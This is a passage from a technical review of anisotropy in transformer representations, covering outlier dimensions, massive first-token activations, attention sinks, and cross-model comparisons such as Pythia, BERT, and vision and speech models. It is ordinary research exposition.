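At initialization, attention in a decoder is close to a plain average over the tokens so far. When Wang and colleagues subtracted this average from the attention weights, they suppressed the growth in similarity between token representations, as their formula predicts. This is the clearest evidence that averaging itself makes the token representations of an untrained model similar. When a 48-layer Post-Norm model collapsed in training, its loss stayed near that of predicting every token by its overall frequency, which is the best a model can do if it represents all positions identically.

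In these models, the feed-forward layers slightly reduced the similarity, by at most about 0.011 per layer. Similarity rises in random networks with sigmoid or GELU activations, but Wang and colleagues use SwiGLU, which multiplies each activation by a second number that is as often negative as positive at the start of training. The products average to zero, so they do not give all tokens a common vector. Dong and colleagues found that feed-forward layers can slow collapse if they amplify differences enough.

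Dong and colleagues concluded that normalization plays no role, since rescaling vectors cannot raise the rank of a matrix. Wu and colleagues disproved the general claim in 2024. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), they showed that attention with layer normalization can settle into stable states of any rank from 1 to full. In idealized models that treat depth as continuous time, however, all tokens eventually collapse into one cluster under every normalization scheme considered in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025). The schemes differ in speed, which matters more than the final state for a real network with a few dozen layers. In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025), token directions converge exponentially fast under Post-Norm but only polynomially under Pre-Norm.

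Trained networks with working skip connections do not seem to collapse easily. The experiments in *Force without transmission* (2026) produced collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters by weakening the skip connection. With the connection intact, neither larger starting weights nor rising weight decay caused collapse.

### Likeness within a text and across texts

Rank collapse concerns tokens of the same text. Noci and colleagues stress that they study how tokens within one sequence relate, unlike earlier work on random networks, which compared separate inputs. Anisotropy usually refers to pairs drawn from a whole collection, as in Godey and colleagues' sampling. Every text can therefore collapse completely while the collection shows almost no anisotropy. In a collection of 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, for example, all tokens of a text could share one vector while the vectors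 of different texts point in unrelated directions. Only one pair in a thousand would come from the same text, so the average cosine over the collection would be about 0.001.

Averaging makes the outputs for different texts similar only if the input vectors share a common component, though a small one is enough. Attention weights sum to 1, so attention passes this component on in full, while equal weights largely average out the rest. Suppose the input vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.01, and are otherwise unrelated. The mean of 512 of them then has a squared length of about 0.012, of which 0.010 comes from the common component. Attention with equal weights would therefore add to every position a vector with about 84% of its squared length in a component that all texts share. The figure would be lower for real texts, because the words in a text are related.

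Longer texts should strengthen this effect. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on random attention layers (not the study of image and text models with the same title), describes a collapse that sets in as the context grows, even within a single layer. The direction of the attention matrix that corresponds to averaging comes to dominate all the others.

In this respect, attention amplifies an existing shift, which has to come from the input embeddings, the biases, or activations with a positive mean. This also fits the untrained block, where output cosine exceeded input cosine at every level of the added shift. To measure how much of a trained model's anisotropy comes from averaging within texts, researchers would have to report the average cosine separately for pairs from the same text and pairs from different texts, but most of the studies cited here give a single figure.

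The amplification in an untrained Pre-Norm model is also far too weak to explain what Holmström and colleagues measured. The input embeddings of Qwen3-32B have an average cosine of 0.02. Growth by a factor of 1.6 would raise this to about 0.03, but all their decoders reached 0.85 or more at mid-depth. Training must therefore cause the layers to add something much larger to the hidden states than random attention does.

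## Extreme coordinates and first-token activations

In many models, part of what trained layers add to the hidden states, and random attention does not, is a few very large values. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than the rest across many tokens. Massive activations are extremely large values at a few coordinates of a few tokens, often including the first in the text. Either can produce a high anisotropy score even when the hidden states point in nearly unrelated directions once those coordinates or tokens are excluded.

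A large coordinate shared by two vectors can give them a high cosine similarity even when their other coordinates are unrelated. For example, the vectors u = (1, 1, a) and v = (1, −1, a) are perpendicular in their first two coordinates, and their cosine is a²/(a² + 2). This is 0 when a is 0, 0.33 when a is 1, 0.82 when a is 3 and 0.98 when a is 10. In a model with 768 coordinates, the shared value has to be larger to have the same effect. If each of the other 767 coordinates is randomly 1 or −1, a shared value of 28 brings the average cosine to about 0.5.

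### How few coordinates make up the cosine

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging each term over many pairs gives that coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia:

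| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 0.48 | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.49 | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 80% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.71 | 73% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 3 | 0.05 | 16% | 18% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | over 99% |
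| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally to the average cosine similarity, each would account for 0.13% of it. In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the largest coordinate were exactly 180 in every token, the average cosine similarity would be 0.99. The measured value is 0.88, probably because that coordinate varies widely between tokens.

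Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates, not a property of the whole space. The shares in the table overstate how much of the anisotropy these coordinates explain, because removing a coordinate also shortens the vectors. Suppose two vectors each have a squared length of 1,000 and their dot product is 920, of which 900 comes from an outlier coordinate with the same value in both. The cosine is 0.92, and the outlier accounts for 98% of it. Removing the outlier leaves a dot product of 20 and squared lengths of 100, so the cosine is still 0.2.

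Timkey and van Schijndel report that the average cosine is at most 0.25 in every layer of every model once the five coordinates that contribute most are removed. This cannot include GPT-2's input layer, where the five largest coordinates supply at most 26% of an average cosine of 0.48. By the ratio formula, an average cosine of 0.25 corresponds to a mean vector half as long as a typical one. That shift is as large as any Mu and Viswanath found in their static word vectors, so the representations may well have an ordinary mean shift in addition to the outlier coordinates.

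The same coordinates also determine which pairs of tokens look similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the cosine similarities between tokens explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. Removing three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer reduced the figure to 23%. In the input layers of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, removing coordinates hardly changed the similarities.

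One remedy is to standardize the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer, and the last layers did as well as the middle ones. The late layers therefore keep information about word meaning that is not visible in the cosine similarity of the raw vectors. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary too much.

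### Three proposed origins

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found the outliers in the layer normalization parameters. They looked for coordinates where the scaling factor g and the bias b were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates. Zeroing g and b at both coordinates in all 12 layers, 48 parameters in total, raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to RoBERTa raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect.

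When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the outliers in a brief experiment, the space became relatively uniform, and they called the outliers the likely cause of the anisotropy. Of layer normalization's two parameters, the bias is the more likely cause, because it adds the same number to the coordinate in every hidden state. A large scaling factor only stretches the coordinate, so it raises the average cosine only if the coordinate's values already average away from zero. Layer normalization can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's layers don't end with it. In GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues saw a similar effect when they disabled output weights of the feed-forward layers.

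In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) traced the outliers to the position embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to the input to mark each token's place. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth onward, and also the largest in the average hidden state of the later layers. Zeroing the outliers made the hidden states of both models nearly isotropic. Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position embeddings, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position embeddings.

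The encoder trained without position embeddings may lack outliers simply because it learned so little. It could not tell one word order from another, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the distortion in BERT remained when they zeroed selected weights in the input layer, including the position embeddings. Both results can be true if position information leads the model to develop outliers during training and the later layers then produce them on their own.

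Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, connected the outliers to token frequency. In BERT-base, the size of the hidden state at the two outlier coordinates correlated with the token's frequency in the pretraining data much more strongly than at random coordinates. The correlation peaked in the middle layers for one coordinate and in the early layers for the other. Without the outliers, the model predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. Its attention heads also stopped attending from every position to the same few tokens, usually special tokens and punctuation.

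In BERT, the special token that opens every text is also extremely frequent, so position and frequency are hard to separate. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the analysis without special tokens, and the overall pattern held. Their evidence is still correlational, and one of their results counts against frequency as a general cause. They found outliers in a vision transformer, which takes image patches as input and has no vocabulary with skewed token frequencies. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest that those models' tiny vocabularies might explain the absence.

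### Anisotropy without outliers

Outlier dimensions are not necessary for anisotropy. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) reports that in the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average cosine was between 0.24 and 0.27 in each of six languages, but no coordinate contributed more than 4.1% of it. In English BERT, the average was 0.34, and one coordinate contributed 38.5%.

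Despite this contrast, both models seem to have a similar shift spread over many coordinates, with an additional outlier in English BERT. Subtracting the largest coordinate's contribution lowers English BERT's 0.34 to 0.21 and multilingual BERT's 0.24 to 0.23 on English text. Rajaee and Pilehvar also argued that position embeddings cannot be responsible for outliers, since multilingual BERT has position embeddings too. That shows only that position embeddings are not sufficient to cause outliers, whereas Luo and colleagues' experiment concerned whether they are necessary.

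Whether a model has outliers also depends on how they are defined. Rajaee and Pilehvar looked for coordinates of the average last-layer hidden state that lay three standard deviations from the rest, and found no major ones in multilingual BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues examined the normalization parameters of all layers and found three outlier dimensions in the same model. Removing them raised the loss from 1.93 to 6.92. Multilingual training does not prevent outliers under either definition, since *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) notes that Rajaee and Pilehvar did find them in XLM-R, another multilingual encoder.

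Machina and Mercer reported no correlation between outlier dimensions and isotropy, mainly in the Pythia family. This does not contradict Timkey and van Schijndel's findings, because the two studies measured different things. Machina and Mercer applied Kovaleva and colleagues' definition of outliers to the parameters of the final layer normalization, while Timkey and van Schijndel measured the values of the hidden states in every layer. An unusual parameter in the final normalization need not produce a large shared value in its output, and it does not affect the layers below. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the share of the average cosine that a coordinate contributes changes greatly with depth. XLNet's largest coordinate contributes 4% of a tiny average cosine in layer 2 and nearly all of a large one in layer 11.

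Machina and Mercer also point out that outliers depend on the choice of axes. If one of 1,000 coordinates is always 100 and the rest are random numbers of size 1, the average cosine is 0.91. Rotating the vectors to spread their shared part equally across all coordinates leaves this average unchanged, but each coordinate then averages only about 3.2 and contributes about a thousandth of the average cosine. The axes are not arbitrary in a transformer, since normalization and Adam both treat each coordinate separately, which may be why shifts so often line up with them. But finding the coordinate where a shift appears does not explain what causes it.

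Some measures of anisotropy miss outlier coordinates that have the same value in every token. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning et al., 2025) defines anisotropy as the largest variance of the centered hidden states in any direction divided by the smallest. A coordinate that equals 100 in every token has no variance, so it does not raise this ratio, although it can account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity. The ratio can also be very large because of a single direction in which the hidden states barely vary.

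### Massive activations and compressed middle layers

Massive activations have nearly the opposite effect on the measures. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarizes what researchers have found since 2024. A model typically has fewer than ten of them, each a few orders of magnitude larger than the other values. They often occur on the first token, a period or a line break. They appear in the early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle and shrink in the last few layers. Anisotropy follows a similar pattern across the layers of many decoders, which makes massive activations an obvious candidate cause.

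The extreme first-token activations also arise abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them to a single layer in several model families. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalization before the feed-forward part gives the first token a larger output than the others, and the feed-forward part then amplifies it. The first token's values grow several hundredfold in this one layer, and the residual connections carry them to later layers. After layer 7, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even though Qwen3-4B does not add a special token at the start.

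A vector this long dominates any measure based on squared lengths. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound. Put the hidden states of one text into a matrix with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first row, R the summed squared lengths of the others, and α the average squared cosine between the other rows and the first, weighted by squared length. The largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

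σ₁² ≥ M + αR

If we project every row onto the direction of the first row, the squared projections sum to M + αR. The largest such sum for any direction is σ₁², so the top direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

If the first vector in a 1,024-token text has length 100 and the others have length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 1,023, so the top direction holds at least about 91% of the total squared length even if α is zero. With a first vector of length 1,000, it holds 99.9%. Yet the average cosine is zero if all the vectors are perpendicular. Subtracting the mean changes little, because it removes only about a thousandth of the first vector. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers of decoders, using centered data. First tokens may therefore account for much of that peak if the samples included them.

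Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the theory on six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 math problems. They measured compression by an entropy similar to effective rank but computed from squared singular values. The entropy fell sharply at the layer where the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in this length had an average correlation of −0.9. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grew longer, the gap narrowed to less than a factor of ten, and the entropy recovered. The same imbalance arises differently in Gemma 7B. All its vectors start out long, and the model shortens every one except the first token's.

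They also deleted what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of that token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the others' lengths, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in stages, and only removing all the stages eliminated the compression.

This is convincing evidence that massive activations cause the low entropy, as the algebra predicts. It does not establish that the other tokens cluster together. The bound holds for any α, and in the middle layers αR is small next to M because M is so large. The value of α would be more informative, since it measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Another direct test would be to drop the first row from the matrix and recompute the entropy, without changing the model.

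### Leaving out the first token

Timkey and van Schijndel measured average cosine similarity separately for first tokens and for tokens in all other positions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the hidden states of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99 with each other. Tokens in all other positions still averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa, so both models remain anisotropic without the first token. Most of the remaining anisotropy presumably comes from the outlier dimensions, which are large across many tokens. There seem to be no comparable figures for recent decoders.

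First tokens can also have only a limited effect on the average cosine, because cosine gives every vector equal weight regardless of length. If a share f of the sampled vectors all point the same way and the rest are unrelated, the average cosine is f². First tokens make up one in 128 of Timkey and van Schijndel's sample, so they alone would contribute less than 0.0001. They would have to make up 92% of the sample to produce an average of 0.85. A high average over individually sampled tokens, such as Machina and Mercer report for the middle layers of large Pythia models, must therefore come mainly from the other tokens.

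The first token can dominate the measured similarity when a study averages the hidden states of each text into one vector. Suppose each text has 20 tokens, the first token's vector has length 1,000 and points the same way in every text, and the other vectors have length 1 and unrelated directions. Each text's average is then almost entirely the first token's vector, and the cosine between any two averages exceeds 0.999. Leaving the first token out of each average would lower the cosine to about zero.

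However, dropping the first position may not remove every massive activation. Massive activations tend to coincide with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from all later positions, and sinks can occur elsewhere. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports an example with sinks at the 1st, 21st and 22nd tokens, all with massive activations in the same coordinates. Models also differ in what triggers a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token of Llama 2 7B to the 16th position. A sink formed there, but the one at the first position barely changed. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that in Mistral, by contrast, the sink largely disappears without the start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found the same dependence in models trained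 with a start token always in first position, while models trained without one used whatever token came first as the sink. Excluding tokens by the length of their hidden states is therefore safer than excluding them by position.

Even when the sink token is left out of the sample, the remaining tokens may share its direction. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports, for models including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, that the sink token's normalized hidden state stays nearly fixed from layer to layer while the other tokens gradually turn toward it. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.5 with the sink and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.25. One possible cause is attention, since a head that attends to the sink adds nearly the same vector at every position and in every text. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the sink's value vectors as close to zero, so each such head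 should add only a little.

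## What comparisons across model families rule out

Each explanation so far depends on some feature of the model or its training, such as rare tokens, weight tying, Adam, self-attention or added position vectors. Different models lack different features, so comparing them can serve as a rough test of these explanations. A feature is not necessary for anisotropy if a model without it is anisotropic, and not sufficient if a model with it is isotropic. Model families usually differ in several ways, so comparing them is better for ruling out causes than for measuring how much each one contributes.

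If one ingredient were the main cause, changing it should have the effects below. A dash means that the theory makes no firm prediction.

| Ingredient | Change | Output embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Characters or bytes instead of words | Nearly isotropic | Nearly isotropic, if they inherit the problem from the embeddings |
| Skewed word frequencies | Sound or images instead of text | – | Nearly isotropic |
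| Weight tying | Separate input and output embeddings | – | Less anisotropic, especially in early layers |
| Adam's unequal steps | Larger batches, stronger weight decay | Smaller mean shift | Little change |
| Self-attention | Another way of mixing positions | – | Nearly isotropic |
| Position embeddings | No position vectors added to the input | – | No outlier dimensions |

### Models with few rare tokens

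Godey and colleagues looked for anisotropy in four designs that read characters or bytes instead of whole tokens. The designs differ in how far they remove rare tokens. CharacterBERT builds each word's vector from its characters but still learns to predict words. CANINE merges neighboring characters before the main stack of layers. Its CANINE-s version learns to predict pieces of words, and its CANINE-c version learns to predict single characters. MANTa-LM and ByT5 read and write bytes, although MANTa-LM groups them into longer units internally.

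The researchers ran Wikipedia text through each model and averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states. Every model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM, which use only characters or bytes, seemed even more anisotropic than the models that predict words or word pieces. If rare tokens were the main cause, these three models should be less anisotropic than the others. The most closely matched pair is ByT5 and T5, the token-based model it derives from, and both have extremely anisotropic decoders.

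A byte vocabulary still has some rare tokens. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and English rarely uses the upper half of the range. The rare-word mechanism could therefore still act on ByT5's output embeddings, which Godey and colleagues did not measure. Repeated characters can also raise the average cosine similarity in character models, but by at most about 0.08, because two characters drawn at random from English text are the same about 8% of the time. Neither point is enough to defend the claim that hidden states are anisotropic because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens.

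Protein models are a better test of whether rare tokens cause anisotropy, because they treat a protein as a string of about 20 kinds of amino acid, none of them rare in the way that most words are. Hakim, Roy and Rahman (2025), in *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models*, still found ProtBERT and ProtXLNet highly anisotropic. By IsoScore, their representations used only 2 to 14 dimensions.

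A third protein model, ProteinBERT, was more isotropic. Hakim and colleagues attribute this to its additional training data, which are annotations of what each protein does. Its architecture is at least as plausible an explanation, because it largely replaces self-attention with convolutions, which combine neighboring positions using the same learned weights regardless of position or content.

### Speech and images

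Godey and colleagues tested whether anisotropy comes from language by measuring three families of speech transformers (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) on Common Voice recordings. Every layer of every model had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from sound alone, but Whisper is a weak test because it learns to transcribe speech into text tokens and so has a skewed output vocabulary.

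A later study of speech suggests that this anisotropy comes largely from one coordinate. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) examined XLSR-53, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. It reports an anisotropy of 0.46 for 1,000 pairs of vectors sampled from Spanish recordings. (The paper's formula averages 1 minus the cosine, so the average cosine may be 0.54.) In layers 1 to 23, one coordinate had a mean roughly three to ten times the next largest. In layer 12 its mean was 90, compared with 15 for the next largest and a median of 0.9. If most of the 1,024 coordinates average about 0.9, that one coordinate supplies nearly nine tenths of the squared length of the mean vector.

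Rosina Fernandez and colleagues also compared pairs of vectors from the same recording with pairs from different recordings, and found similar distributions of cosines. If attention had made the vectors alike by averaging within each recording, pairs from the same recording should have been clearly more similar. The result is consistent with a component that all recordings share, such as an outlier dimension. It doesn't explain where that component comes from, but word frequencies cannot be the source in a model trained without text.

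Anisotropy varies more among vision models. Godey and colleagues ran four transformers (ViT, BEiT, MiT and DeiT) on ImageNet photographs. MiT appeared isotropic, and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer. ViT uses standard self-attention throughout, so self-attention is not sufficient for a high average cosine. DeiT has almost the same architecture as ViT and differs mainly in its training, yet of the two, Godey and colleagues list only ViT as an exception. Differences in training may therefore matter as much as the presence of attention.

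They also measured convolutional image networks, and most were isotropic. This contrast with image transformers is the best evidence in their survey that the transformer architecture causes anisotropy. But the convolutional group includes CvT, a vision transformer with added convolutions, and MiT, which also combines attention with convolutions, so both belong at least partly with the transformers. The vectors also differ, because the researchers flattened the convolutional networks' feature grids into long vectors, while a transformer has one vector for each image patch.

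Unlike the other convolutional networks, ResNet-50 started out anisotropic and became more isotropic with depth. Godey and colleagues suggest that batch normalization, which subtracts each feature's mean over a batch of images, may keep the other networks isotropic, but they point out that ConvNeXt is isotropic without it. ResNet-50 is stronger evidence against the idea, because it uses batch normalization and is still anisotropic in its early layers.

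A likelier reason is that each block of ResNet-50 ends by setting all negative values to zero. Vectors without negative coordinates cannot have a negative cosine with each other. If the values were normally distributed around zero before this step, the average cosine after it would be 1/π, or about 0.32. If only one value in ten stayed positive, the average would be about 0.06, so activations that grow sparser with depth would produce the observed decline. A shift of this kind can arise without attention, rare tokens or a particular optimizer.

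### Whether the anisotropy is always a shift

In the same survey, Godey and colleagues tested whether the norm of the mean hidden state increases with the average cosine similarity. They found no significant correlation in several models, including GPT-2, HuBERT, the base version of Whisper, CANINE-c and one size of MANTa. They also found none in most convolutional networks, though they did find one in transformers that process images. They concluded that drift away from the origin does not always explain anisotropy.

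The test has little statistical power, because each layer supplies only one data point. A model with 12 layers plus an input layer has 13 points, and a correlation below about 0.55 would not count as significant. If a network is isotropic in every layer, its average cosine also hardly varies between layers, so there is little variation to correlate. For GPT-2, the result depended on whether the researchers correlated the values or their ranks.

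A high average cosine always implies a shared direction, even where the length of the raw mean does not track the average cosine. The survey therefore contains no example of a high average cosine without a shift.

### Untied embeddings

The main counterexample to the view that transformers must be anisotropic is the untied Pythia family, whose models share their training data and general design but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Machina and Mercer measured average cosines between hidden states on up to 425 million sentences from the models' own training data. The text came from eight sources, including emails, parliamentary debates, math problems and Wikipedia, and the source made no significant difference. For the stored vectors they computed I(W). Their results show different patterns at different sizes:

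| Pythia size | I(W) of output embeddings | Average cosine in the middle layers | Average cosine in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M and 160M | Far lower than in the larger models | Fairly low | High, after a sharp jump |
| 410M | Between 0.73 and 0.82 | Fairly low | Lower again after a gradual rise |
| 1.4B | Between 0.73 and 0.82 | High | Low, after a sharp drop |
| 6.9B | About 0.77 | Very high | 0.14 |

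The highest I(W) in earlier work was 0.52. Subtracting the mean raised I(W) almost to 1 for the larger Pythia models, so nearly all the anisotropy in their output embeddings is a common shift. An I(W) of 0.77 implies a mean of length 0.26, but the average cosine remains uncertain because it also depends on the length of the embeddings. It is about 0.07 if a typical embedding has length 1, and 0.27 if the length is 0.5. Reporting cosines for the output embeddings as well would have settled how isotropic they are.

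Untying the input and output embeddings is not sufficient for isotropy. The two smallest Pythia models have untied weights, yet they were the least isotropic of all the models that Machina and Mercer compared. GPT-NeoX-20B is also untied and resembles Pythia in architecture, data and training, but its output embeddings were clearly less isotropic than those of the large Pythia models. Machina and Mercer were surprised by this gap and cite it as a reason for a proper ablation study. GPT-NeoX-20B still ranked next after the large Pythia models, ahead of OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, which Machina and Mercer list as tied.

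Falcon-7B's embedding cloud also has a different shape. Subtracting the mean significantly raised I(W) for the other decoders but not for Falcon-7B. Machina and Mercer plotted its output embeddings in two dimensions and found an odd structure that centering did not change. So a common drift of all tokens, whether caused by rare words or by Adam, cannot be the main explanation for anisotropy in this model.

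*Representational Capacity* (2026), a paper on how many distinct features a model's vectors can hold, also links weight tying to similar embeddings. It sorts models into two classes by how similar their embeddings are, and nearly all of those in the high-similarity class are tied. In untied models, the input and output vectors of the same token were largely perpendicular, and the paper suggests that using one matrix for both prevents the embeddings from spreading out evenly. This evidence is correlational, and the models also differ in other respects.

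The two matrices can be related even when a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular. In an untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that the average cosine between these vectors was 0.012, but rose to 0.44 after they rotated one matrix to match the other as closely as possible. The matrices therefore arrange tokens in partly similar ways but point them in different directions. Rotating a matrix doesn't change the angles between its vectors, so the orientation of one matrix relative to the other doesn't show whether either is anisotropic.

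### How anisotropy develops in Pythia

If rare tokens drifted steadily in one direction, I(W) should fall throughout training. Over the 21 checkpoints that Machina and Mercer examined, only the 6.9-billion-parameter model came close to this pattern. In the 70-million and 410-million models, I(W) dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered. Only the 70-million model then collapsed, starting about a third of the way through training. Subtracting the mean restored almost perfect isotropy at every checkpoint, so this collapse was mostly a growing shift in the mean.

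The hidden states in the last layer of the 70-million-parameter model changed at about the same time as the embeddings. Their average cosine similarity rose sharply in the middle third of training and then more slowly, whereas in the 410-million-parameter model it mostly fell. We would expect embeddings and hidden states to change together if each reinforced the other. Machina and Mercer describe the late collapse as a snowball effect of this kind, in which hidden states that point in similar directions have pushes on the wrong tokens that add up instead of canceling. They do not identify what starts the effect.

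An explanation that concerns only the output embeddings would miss part of the difference between small and large Pythia models, because their attention and feed-forward layers also develop differently during training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) measured the effective rank of the weights through which these layers write to the hidden states. This rank settled early in larger models but kept falling throughout training in smaller ones. After 20% of training, the outputs of the feed-forward layers in the 2.8-billion-parameter model had a similarity of 0.8 to their final state, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest models.

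### How both titles can be right

The evidence in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* and *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* concerns different vectors, so both sets of findings can hold despite the contradictory titles. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if its hidden states have high cosine similarity to one another in at least one layer. Machina and Mercer base their case mainly on the output embeddings and the last layer. Pythia-6.9B fits both descriptions because its middle layers are highly anisotropic, while its input embeddings are nearly isotropic, its output embeddings are fairly isotropic, and its last layer has an average cosine of 0.14. An average cosine of 0.14 still means that the vectors, when rescaled to length 1, share a common component of length about 0.37.

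Both titles are too strong if taken literally. Anisotropy is not inherent to self-attention in general, since ViT and MiT use self-attention but do not have high cosine similarities. The large Pythia models do not show that a large language model can avoid anisotropy altogether, since the 1.4-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions are anisotropic in their middle layers.

Pythia-410M comes closer to being isotropic, with fairly low average cosine similarities in most layers. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations compress its hidden states into a few directions, so whether even this model counts as isotropic depends on the measure.

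### Changed training settings

Comparisons between published models cannot separate architecture from training. Kulkarni and colleagues varied the training settings within a single architecture. All 108 of their models follow the design of OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, with six layers, RMS normalization and 50,304 tokens. The researchers trained them with AdamW on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile, the collection used for Pythia. They varied the batch from 32 to 512 sequences and the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5, and also changed the learning rate and how far it fell by the end. The main trends were:

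| Change | Effective rank of output embeddings | Average cosine of output embeddings | I(W) of output embeddings | Average cosine of final hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls | Hardly changes |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Falls | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
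| Higher final learning rate | Rises | Falls | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| More training tokens | Rises | Falls | Rises | Inconsistent |

The same architecture, data and optimizer can produce output embeddings with very different degrees of anisotropy. This rules out explanations that treat the anisotropy as a fixed consequence of the transformer design, or of skewed token frequencies alone.

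The effects of batch size and weight decay are consistent with the Adam account. With a fixed amount of text, batches of 32 sequences take 16 times as many steps as batches of 512, and a rare token is the correct answer in a smaller share of those steps. Both differences give the mean embedding more opportunity to drift, while weight decay pulls it back toward the origin. But the rare-word account predicts much the same effects, because smaller batches mean more steps that only push rare tokens away, and weight decay limits how far they can go. This comparison therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts, whereas the Coupled Adam experiments did so by changing only the second moments. The inconsistent effect of the learning rate is harder for the Adam account to explain, since larger steps should cause more drift.

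Kulkarni and colleagues found that models trained on more text had more isotropic output embeddings. Those models also had larger batches, because every token budget used the same number of steps, so batch size alone might explain the difference. Pythia-70M, trained with a fixed batch size, became less isotropic over the last two thirds of its training.

The final hidden states varied less than the output embeddings, and in one group of models they moved in the opposite direction. Weak weight decay lowered I(W), meaning the output embeddings became less isotropic, but the hidden states of these models tended to have substantially lower cosines than those of the other models. This is strong evidence against the common assumption that crowded output embeddings make hidden states crowded. However, the comparison covers only the last layer and the last token of each text, in models of at most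 75 million parameters. It does not include the middle layers, where large decoders are most anisotropic.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether small models always collapse late in training. They trained an OLMo-style model that matched Pythia-14M's configuration except for one architectural difference. In each Pythia layer, attention and the feed-forward part read the same input in parallel, whereas in OLMo the feed-forward part reads the result of attention. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss got worse and the effective rank of its output embeddings fell sharply. The OLMo version showed neither change, so small size and skewed token frequencies are not sufficient to cause a late collapse.

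The researchers suspect that the side-by-side arrangement contributes to the collapse, but it cannot be sufficient, since the large Pythia models have the same arrangement and do not collapse. A low effective rank does not by itself explain the worse loss. When the researchers trained the OLMo version on 8 billion tokens with batches of 32, its effective rank dropped much lower, but gradually, and its loss did not get worse.

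### Models without attention

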